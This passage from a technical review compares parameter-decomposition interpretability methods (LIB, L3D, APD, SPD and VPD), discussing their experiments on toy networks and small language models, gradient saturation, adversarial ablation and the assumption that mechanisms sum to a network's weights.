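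Subnetworks 59, 21, 51 and 39 each have an obvious theme, but 53 and 85 do not. Even the theme of 76, one of the selected examples, is hard to name. It may involve whether a sentence continues after a phrase such as "in the park".

Subnetwork 51 is perhaps the most interesting of these, because whether "Tim" should become "Timmy" can depend on which name the story used earlier, and attention can supply that information. By contrast, "you" follows "Thank" whatever came before. Chrisman and colleagues chose a middle block to avoid subnetworks that correspond perfectly to one input token or one output token, but the top examples for subnetwork 59 correspond to one of each.

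They say that most of the 100 subnetworks correspond to something a person can interpret, and leave readers to label them. The top examples often support this, but they don't always show how a subnetwork differs from the others. The top texts for subnetworks 63 and 65 all end in a form of "do", and the most affected token is always "not". But L3D used 63 on 5.7 per cent of samples and 65 on 24.3 per cent, so 65 must also do something its top five texts don't show.

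One text, which ends partway through the word "giggled" or "giggles", is among the top five for three different subnetworks. This is probably because the impact score does not correct for the size of a sample's gradient, so a text with an unusually large gradient can score highly for many subnetworks. Matena and Raffel avoided this problem in NPEFF by scaling all their Fisher matrices to the same size.

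The image model shows the same mixture. For one subnetwork, "folding chair" was the most affected class on all ten top images. For another, the most affected classes included tick, barometer, snow leopard, African elephant and pedestal. Chrisman and colleagues think that finding the pixels responsible might make such subnetworks clearer, since the subnetworks could be detecting shapes that are not obvious from the whole image. Another possible reason they are unclear is that MobileNetV3-small uses different classes from CIFAR-100, so many of the images may have been unfamiliar to it.

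### Missing baselines, blind scoring and interventions

Without a baseline, we can't easily tell how much L3D contributed to these results. Sorting the texts by their last word would also produce a group that ends in "Thank". A fairer baseline would be the top texts for other directions in parameter space, such as the singular vectors of the same gradients or random directions. The errors are also hard to judge, because we don't know how well ten singular vectors per sample would have rebuilt the gradients.

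Chrisman and colleagues chose and judged the examples themselves, knowing which method had produced them. Raters could instead judge the top texts for each subnetwork mixed with random groups of texts, without knowing which were which. Matena and Raffel's raters found a theme in at most 3 per cent of random groups, so this test can separate real themes from imagined ones. Including texts with middling scores would also help, because if L3D uses subnetwork 76 on 41 per cent of new texts, the five in the table are about 0.1 per cent of the texts on which it is used.

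The most serious gap is that Chrisman and colleagues do not report moving the weights of either model along a subnetwork, as they did for two of the toy models. The lists of affected tokens come from derivatives, so they are predictions about tiny changes. A direct test would be to move the weights along subnetwork 59 and check whether "you" becomes less likely after "Thank" while other predictions stay the same. Such tests are feasible, since Christensen and Smith used SPD to find directions in the weights of GPT-2 small and then removed them. This greatly reduced the probability that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and had much less effect on their Tiger Woods example.

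### Saturation and small gradients

Interventions matter because L3D relies on gradients at a single point, while researchers usually want to know what happens when they change or remove a whole mechanism. Chrisman and colleagues support the use of local gradients by citing two other methods, although these change activations and L3D changes weights. Attribution patching uses gradients to choose which activations to replace. Steering vectors add the difference between two inputs' activations and can work even when that difference is scaled up.

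A saturated softmax, which may have hidden interactions from LIB, can mislead L3D too. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and a weight w makes the first token's score higher by 10w. The softmax then gives the first token the share

a = 1/(1 + e^(−10w)).

At w = 1 the share a is 0.99995. Its derivative with respect to w is 10a(1 − a), or about 0.00045, so by linear extrapolation, setting w to zero would lower the share by about 0.00045. The share would actually fall to 0.5, a drop about 1,100 times as large. The gradient is close to zero even though the weight determines where the head attends.

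In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues warn that gradients through a saturated softmax systematically underestimate the effect of ablation. This matters for the TinyStories trial because L3D was decomposing an attention block, which uses a softmax. If a weight's entry in every gradient is tiny, L3D can leave that weight out and still reconstruct the gradients accurately.

Random references can't correct for small output gradients caused by saturation inside the network, because they change only how much each output's gradient contributes.

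Saturation can also occur in the model's final probabilities, depending on the divergence measure. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99995 and the reference gives it 0.5. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If the model's output comes first, the derivative with respect to the score for "yes" is about 0.00045. If the reference comes first, the derivative is the difference between the two probabilities, about 0.5. The paper does not specify the order for the two trials, but many of the top texts have nearly certain continuations, such as "a" after "Once upon", which suggests that the reference came first.

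Chrisman and colleagues also propose studying the reconstruction error to find out what L3D misses. This would reveal gradients that the subnetworks cannot reconstruct, but it would not reveal w, because w contributes almost nothing to the gradients. Only a large change to the weights, such as ablation, would show that w matters.

### Spare weights and universal mechanisms

Chrisman and colleagues suspect that L3D works only because large networks have more weights than they need, and they have no remedy if so. They also say that circuits in a more tightly packed network might no longer be sparsely active. One could investigate this by training models of several sizes on the same stories and measuring how far the weights can move along a subnetwork before predictions on unrelated texts change. The researchers hope L3D will help show which parts of a model have too many or too few weights.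 A high reconstruction error would not be enough to show this, because using too few subnetworks would also raise it.

They also leave open how to treat a "scaffolding" that every output uses. The two trials allowed for one, since each sample could use ten subnetworks on average, but L3D did not find any. In the language model, the most widely used subnetwork was subnetwork 76, which was active on 41 per cent of samples. In the image model, at least four subnetworks were active on more than half of the images, and the most widely used was active on 68 per cent.

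The models may still have universal mechanisms. Damaging such a mechanism might produce an output unlike any normal one, but L3D compares only normal outputs and is not designed to detect such changes.

### Circuits known only by their effects

Chrisman and colleagues also ask whether a circuit is more informative than a feature if we can describe only the circuit's end results, but they leave the question to other researchers. It applies to their own experiments, because "affects 'you' after 'Thank'" could equally describe a feature found by a sparse autoencoder. Each language-model subnetwork includes changes to the matrices that determine where attention goes and to those that determine what it carries, but the paper does not examine which of these changes produce the effect.

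Christensen and Smith trained a small transformer to find an earlier marker in a sequence and output the token after it, then used SPD to split its weights into parts that explained how it did this. In the first layer, the token after the marker attends to the marker by matching its own position to the one that follows the marker. When Christensen and Smith removed the position information that this match needs, the attention fell from 1.0 to 0.09. In the second layer, the last token attends to the token after the marker and copies it. This circuit explains how the network identifies the token after the marker, which a feature that meant "this token follows the marker" would not.

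An unexplained subnetwork could still be useful if changing it had a predictable effect. Chrisman and colleagues suggest, but did not try, fine-tuning a model only along the subnetworks involved in an unwanted behaviour, such as flattering the user, and comparing the results with those from steering vectors.

### Later work on L3D

A limited search found no replication, application or detailed criticism of L3D from 2025 or 2026, although some may exist. Chrisman and colleagues published their code, so others could repeat the experiments. Christensen and Smith describe L3D as concurrent work but extended SPD instead.

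In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues call APD the only linear parameter decomposition method proposed so far. They presumably leave out L3D because their definition requires faithfulness. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues discuss APD, SPD and Christensen and Smith's extension as related work, but not L3D. As future work, they propose expressing the gradients from training in terms of VPD's components to see what a model learns from each training step. Like L3D, this would decompose gradients, but it would use directions that come from the model's weights.

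## What later parameter decomposition kept and what it replaced

LIB changed the coordinates of activations and L3D decomposed gradients, so neither produced parts that add up to the network's weights. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), published about two months before L3D, required its parts to do so. Its successors SPD and VPD kept this requirement but changed how they determine whether the network uses a part on a given input. APD estimates this from gradients. SPD instead removes random amounts of the parts during training, and VPD also searches for the removals that do the most damage.

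### Faithfulness, minimality and simplicity

Braun and colleagues look for vectors in parameter space, called parameter components, that meet three conditions:

- **Faithfulness:** the components sum to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** as few components as possible suffice to reproduce the network's behaviour on any input.
- **Simplicity:** each component involves as little computation as possible, which in practice means few layers and matrices of low rank.

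They derive the last two conditions from the principle that the best description is the shortest. A description of what a network does on one input lists the components it uses. If there are C components, naming one takes log₂C bits, and giving its strength takes α bits for each rank. Two rank-1 parts that always act together take 2log₂C + 2α bits as separate components but only log₂C + 2α as one. If they act on different inputs, merging them wastes bits because the description then includes an idle part. This principle determines how finely to split a network once the user has chosen α. With α at zero, the shortest description treats the whole network as one component, and with a very large α every component has rank 1.

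APD approximates this ideal by repeating three steps:

1. Estimate each component's effect on the output by multiplying its entries by the output's derivatives and adding up the products.
2. Keep the components with the largest effects in the batch, add them together and run the network with only those weights.
3. Adjust the components so that this reduced network gives the original output, all the components sum to the original weights, and the ones in use have low rank.

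### Five components in two dimensions

Unlike LIB, APD can find more parts than a layer has dimensions, as the toy model with five features and two hidden dimensions shows. Its weight matrix W has two rows and five columns, so W is a point in a ten-dimensional parameter space. Each component should contain one column of W and zeros everywhere else. The five components share no nonzero entries, so they are at right angles in parameter space even though the columns lie in only two dimensions. Each component also corresponds to a direction in the hidden layer, so splitting the weights gives an overcomplete set of features as a by-product.

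APD found the five columns. Each column and its best match pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.998, but the matches were on average only 0.893 times as long as the columns. Since the components still summed to W, the missing parts of the columns must have ended up in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that interference between the features caused this shrinkage. The result was also fragile. They had to take the derivatives from the decomposed network instead of the original, which did not help on other networks, and they kept an average of 0.211 components per input. That number would have been hard to choose without knowing that an input contained 0.25 features on average.

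Components can also span layers, because a vector in parameter space has an entry for every weight. Braun and colleagues trained a network to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, using 50 neurons divided equally between two layers. Most of APD's components handled one input each, using the neurons in both layers that contributed to that input's output. Some handled two inputs, which happened more often than when all 50 neurons were in one layer.

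### Removing unused parts in any combination

Components can sum to a network's weights, with only a few needed on each input, and still have nothing to do with how the network works. Suppose a network with weights θ* can translate and do arithmetic. We could train two new networks from scratch, one for each task, with weights P₁ and P₂, and define a third component P₃ = θ* − P₁ − P₂. The three components sum to θ*, and each task needs only one of them, but P₁ and P₂ may not resemble anything in the original network.

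To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues define unused components more strictly. It must be possible to remove them partly or completely, in any combination, without changing the output:

f(x, Σ m_c P_c) ≈ f(x, θ*).

Here m_c is 1 for every component the network uses on x and can be anything from 0 to 1 for the others. The three components above fail this test because P₁ plus half of P₃ is a meaningless mixture of weights.

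Checking every combination of removed components is impossible. APD had 130 components for the 100 functions in a single layer. If an input uses one of them, there are 2¹²⁹ ways to remove some of the rest, or about 7 × 10³⁸, even without partial removals. APD therefore uses gradients instead during training. Afterwards, Braun and colleagues tested the condition by removing a random half of the components. The output changed little on most samples when they kept the components responsible for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when they removed those too. Some components also helped compute the output for a second input, so removing them sometimes increased the error unexpectedly.

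### Random removal instead of gradients

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues replace the gradient estimates and the fixed number of components. They cite evidence from other researchers that gradients are often a poor measure of how much a part of a network matters. If the estimates select the wrong components, training adjusts the wrong ones.

The fixed number was also a problem because nobody knows in advance how many mechanisms a real network uses on an input. Even for the 100 functions, where an average of one was active at a time, no setting worked perfectly. More components took on two functions when APD kept an average of one component per input, while some functions spread over several components when it kept 1.28. The selection also blocks the training signal to every component it leaves out, so a wrongly omitted component gets no signal to correct the mistake.

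SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ.

Like one term of an SVD, a subcomponent reads one direction V and writes another direction U. But the directions of different subcomponents need not be at right angles, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. Each subcomponent takes little memory. For a 768-by-768 matrix, it has 1,536 numbers, compared with about 590,000 in the full matrix.

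For each input, SPD predicts a causal importance g for every subcomponent. This is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far removing the subcomponent would affect the output. A small neural network makes the prediction from V·h, where h is the activation entering the matrix. SPD then draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r.

A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact. With g = 0.95 it loses at most 5 per cent, and with g = 0 it can lose any amount, including all of it. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predicted values of g so that the network still gives its original output after these random reductions. Predicting 1 for every subcomponent would meet this goal by preventing any reduction, so SPD also penalises high values of g. Over many training steps, SPD tests a random sample of the combinations in APD's strict definition.

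This improved the results on the toy model of superposition:

| Network | APD: cosine | APD: relative length | SPD: cosine | SPD: relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the improvement in the components' length to the removal of APD's simplicity penalty, which shrank them while the faithfulness term pushed them toward full size. SPD doesn't need the penalty because its pieces already have rank 1.

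"Stochastic Parameter Decomposition" (SPD) also inserted an identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged, into the middle of the toy model. A sparse dictionary could describe this step with more and more specialised features, a problem called feature splitting. In the network with two hidden dimensions, SPD had 20 subcomponents available but used only two for the identity matrix. Using more would not have helped, because the subcomponents must sum to the matrix. APD failed to find the right parts of this network.

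SPD also contradicted one of APD's results. In the network that computes 100 functions, APD had split the neurons' output weights into roughly one part per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that acted together on every input, which amounts to a single part of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and attribute APD's result to a bad choice of its fixed number. They admit that they had not known the correct answer beforehand, so this mechanism was less certain than those in the superposition model. SPD's result also depends on the penalty on causal importance. If the penalty is too high, the output weights again split into about one part per function, although the reconstruction errors also rise, which gives some warning.

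Unlike APD, SPD cannot learn a mechanism that spans several layers as a single part. Each subcomponent belongs to one matrix, so researchers have to group the subcomponents that act together. Bushnaq and colleagues could group them by inspection in toy networks, including one that spread 102 functions over three layers, where APD had struggled. The results for the deeper networks depended on the random seed.

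### SPD on small transformers

In November 2025, Christensen and Smith adapted SPD to transformers, where the importance of a subcomponent can depend on other tokens. In their example, "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" is probably more important than the first for predicting what follows "manager". SPD's original predictors of causal importance use only one position at a time and may give both the same value. Christensen and Smith therefore put a small attention layer in front of the predictors.

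On the transformer that copies the token after an earlier marker, the method needed one subcomponent in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token. One direction would not be enough to distinguish the 128 possible tokens. The decomposed model reproduced the original's output almost perfectly, but its attention differed noticeably in the first layer, with a KL divergence of 0.385 compared with 0.002 in the second. Most positions in the first layer do not affect the answer, so training did little to make the decomposed model match the original's attention at those positions.

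Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, about the sports played by Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. With so little data, most of the model is unused, and the decomposition can write new computations into the unused parts instead of finding the existing ones. To discourage this, they replaced only a random subset of the layers at a time, so that no subcomponent could depend on another being present. They found 96 active subcomponents in total. After they removed the direction linking Woods to golf, the model could still name him when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had affected only the recall of golf from Woods's name.

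Two sentences can't show whether the same subcomponents explain other text. Christensen and Smith checked the edits on 100 other facts, but they call their evaluation qualitative and specific to these tasks.

### Searching for the most damaging removal

Random reductions can miss the worst case. Suppose one subcomponent raises an output by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both has no effect, but removing only the first lowers the output by 5. If both have a causal importance of zero, SPD reduces each by an independent random amount, and the average size of the change in output is about 1.7. An adversary that chooses the reductions will find the change of 5.

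In VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues add such an adversary, which uses gradient ascent to find values of m, within the range that the causal importances allow, that change the output as much as possible. Training then makes the network's output more robust to these values and to random ones. The method still relies partly on gradients, and a saturated softmax could cause the adversary to miss a damaging removal, though a random draw might still include it.

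VPD also adds a penalty to discourage subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where the job depended on whether the activations pointed along V or against it. A rank-1 subcomponent can sometimes combine two jobs without increasing the penalty on causal importance, so the added penalty grows slightly faster than the number of times a subcomponent is important.

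For example, suppose each job is needed on seven tokens in a batch. The original penalty is 14 whether one subcomponent does both jobs or two subcomponents do one each. Apart from a constant factor, the new penalty is 14 log₂15, or about 55, for one combined subcomponent and 2 × 7 log₂8, or 42, for two separate ones, so VPD favours splitting the jobs.

A third change makes faithfulness exact. SPD's components only approximately sum to the weights, so VPD stores the difference as an extra component for each matrix. VPD always gives this component a causal importance of zero, so training has to make the leftover weights removable.

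### VPD on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on part of The Pile. They decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, and left out the embeddings. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. The model needed an average of 205 at each token position.

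The original model had a loss of 2.71, and using all the subcomponents without the leftover weights gave 2.72. Random reductions raised the loss to 2.84. Keeping only subcomponents with a causal importance above zero gave 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this kind of figure favourably with the 10 per cent for GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder in one layer, because VPD replaces every layer. But GPT-4 is far larger, and they warn that the measure depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

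They also compared VPD with transcoders, sparse dictionaries that learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. When each method used its standard training objective, VPD lost less accuracy at the same level of sparsity under all three ways of counting active parts. This setup gave VPD an advantage, because only its standard objective trains on the model's final output. When they matched the objectives, VPD was no longer consistently better, although its performance depended less on being tested with the objective used in training.

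The evidence on feature splitting is clearer. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents from half to four times that of the main decomposition, between 6,500 and 7,000 remained active throughout. (They used a different threshold for "active" here.) In transcoders, the number of active features grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

In VPD's interpretability test, a language model had to pick the odd one out from several texts that activated the same part and one that did not. With causal importances below 0.1 ignored, VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained in the standard way. So VPD's parts are not much easier to label than those of a good sparse dictionary. Its more distinctive advantage is in attention, where subcomponents can combine weights from several heads.

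In the second layer, for example, one pair of subcomponents directs attention to recent tokens. One was necessary on 96.7 per cent of tokens and the other on 99.8 per cent, and both had substantial weights in several heads. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect. The pair resembles the universal "scaffolding" that L3D did not find. VPD can detect such a part because it tests whether removing the part changes the output in any way.

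The decomposition is only partly robust to the adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. In the usual unit, nats, 0.83 means that the probability of the tokens the original model expects falls to a geometric mean of about 44 per cent of its former value. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so the predictions after 160 steps are worse than uniform guessing.

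They argue that complete robustness may not be desirable, partly because superposition causes small amounts of interference. Suppose removing any of the roughly 9,770 unneeded subcomponents changes an output by one small unit, up or down with equal probability. Reducing them all by random amounts typically changes the output by about 57 units in total, but an adversary that removes only those that shift the output in the same direction can change it by about 4,900. A correct decomposition could therefore still fail against a strong enough adversary, and it is difficult to decide how much failure to accept.

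Bushnaq and colleagues also don't claim their penalties are the best. They note that requiring every combination of subcomponents to be removable is stricter than requiring the same of whole components. They provided a way to group subcomponents into components but rarely used it, so most of their analysis concerns parts of single matrices.

### The five methods compared

| | LIB | L3D | APD | SPD | VPD |
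|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object decomposed | Activations of each layer | Divergence gradients | All decomposed weights as one vector | Each weight matrix | Each weight matrix |
| Number of parts allowed | At most the layer's dimensions | Set by the user; can exceed a layer's dimensions | Set by the user; can exceed a layer's dimensions | Set by the user; can exceed the matrix's rank | Set by the user; can exceed the matrix's rank |
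| Do the parts sum to the weights? | No | No | Approximately | Approximately | Exactly, with the leftover component |
| How use on an input is judged | No separate judgement for each input; edges average over a dataset | Largest coefficients in the rebuilt gradient | Largest gradient attributions | Learned causal importance, with random removal | Learned causal importance, with random and adversarial removal |
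| Largest model tested | GPT-2 small | One block of TinyStories-8M | Toy networks | GPT-2 small, on two sentences (Christensen and Smith) | Language model with 67 million parameters |

The last row doesn't rank the methods by success. LIB ran on the whole of GPT-2 small without making it understandable.

### Documented influence and resemblance

Braun and colleagues say that research on degeneracy in the loss landscape directly inspired APD. Singular learning theory measures how freely the weights can change across all the data. APD finds both directions in which they can change on some inputs and the inputs themselves. The SPD paper also names singular learning theory as a partial inspiration, but it requires that unused parts can be reduced all the way to zero, which is a stronger condition than degeneracy because degeneracy may concern only small changes.

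The link to LIB is less well documented. APD cites neither the LIB paper nor its companion on degeneracy, though four of APD's five authors had worked on LIB. APD's contributions statement credits the idea of splitting the weights into sparsely used directions to Lee Sharkey, the only one of the five who hadn't worked on LIB. Some of LIB's concerns do appear in the text, so influence is plausible, though the paper doesn't claim it. Braun and colleagues criticise sparse dictionaries because features in adjacent layers may interact densely, and they contrast these with features optimised to interact sparsely, which was LIB's aim. They also expect APD's components to ignore directions that have no activation or no effect on later layers, and LIB drops these same directions.

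L3D and APD both keep the largest values in each batch. The APD paper credits this technique to work on sparse autoencoders, so its use in both methods is not evidence that either borrowed it from the other. SPD dropped both this selection and the reliance on gradients. Bushnaq and colleagues describe L3D and NPEFF as somewhat similar to SPD, but contrast the local approximations in those two methods with SPD's direct removals. They thank Brianna Chrisman, L3D's first author, for comments on drafts but do not attribute any part of SPD to L3D.

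SPD and VPD also resemble the SVD of weights. VPD measures how strongly an activation h engages a subcomponent by ‖U‖(V·h). For one component of an SVD, this is the σ(v·h) from Millidge and Black's method. Unlike that method, VPD also measures causal importance separately, because later layers may suppress even a strong signal.

### Whether mechanisms add up

All three later methods assume that a network's mechanisms are vectors that sum to its weights, and that one can remove the unused vectors without affecting the rest. Braun and colleagues call this the assumption of parameter linearity. It is not obvious, because adding weights does not generally add functions. For example, in the network f = d·e·x, the candidate components (e, d) = (2, 1) and (1, −1) compute 2x and −x on their own, but their sum, (3, 0), computes zero instead of x.

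The problem disappears if each component has its own hidden unit, because the two outputs then add up to x. In superposition, components share units, so the method works only if the cross terms are small. Braun and colleagues reply that their toy networks approximately satisfy this assumption, as do theoretical constructions for computing in superposition. Those constructions, some by the same researchers, show that suitable networks can exist but not that training produces them. In a real language model, VPD's modest loss under random reductions is encouraging. Its failure against stronger adversaries could mean that the assumption is wrong, that the decomposition is imperfect or that interference has accumulated, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

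Although SPD and VPD decompose raw weights, they keep some of the independence from coordinates that LIB's theory required. Suppose an invertible matrix M changes the basis between two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂. If W₁ = ΣU_cV_cᵀ, then MW₁ = Σ(MU_c)V_cᵀ, which has the same number of subcomponents with the same ranks. W₂ becomes W₂M⁻¹, which splits into matching pieces. Because M⁻¹ cancels M, removing any subcomponent has the same effect as before. A valid decomposition therefore remains valid in the new coordinates, although training might not find it as easily.

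The methods depend on how a network spreads computation across layers. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that APD may give a higher rank to a computation spread over two layers than to essentially the same computation in one. They suggest that a version of the learning coefficient might measure simplicity better, which would bring the theory of degeneracy back into the method. SPD and VPD have the same problem because they too favour mechanisms within single layers.

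The more recent *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) criticizes the use of the final output to train internal parts. It points out that VPD partly relies on this and was demonstrated on a model with only four layers. The paper proposes activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which learns activation features and weight components together and requires the components in use to reproduce what each matrix does to the model's activations. In this framework, a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition, so the distinction between reading activations and splitting weights is less sharp.

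Matching internal activations could prevent the discrepancy in attention in Christensen and Smith's toy model. Braun and colleagues matched some hidden activations in their experiments, but they had a reason not to match all of them. In superposition, unused components may add noise to the hidden activations, which a later nonlinearity filters out. A decomposition that had to reproduce this noise would include components the network does not need for its answer. Braun and colleagues left open how much of the hidden activations a decomposition should match.
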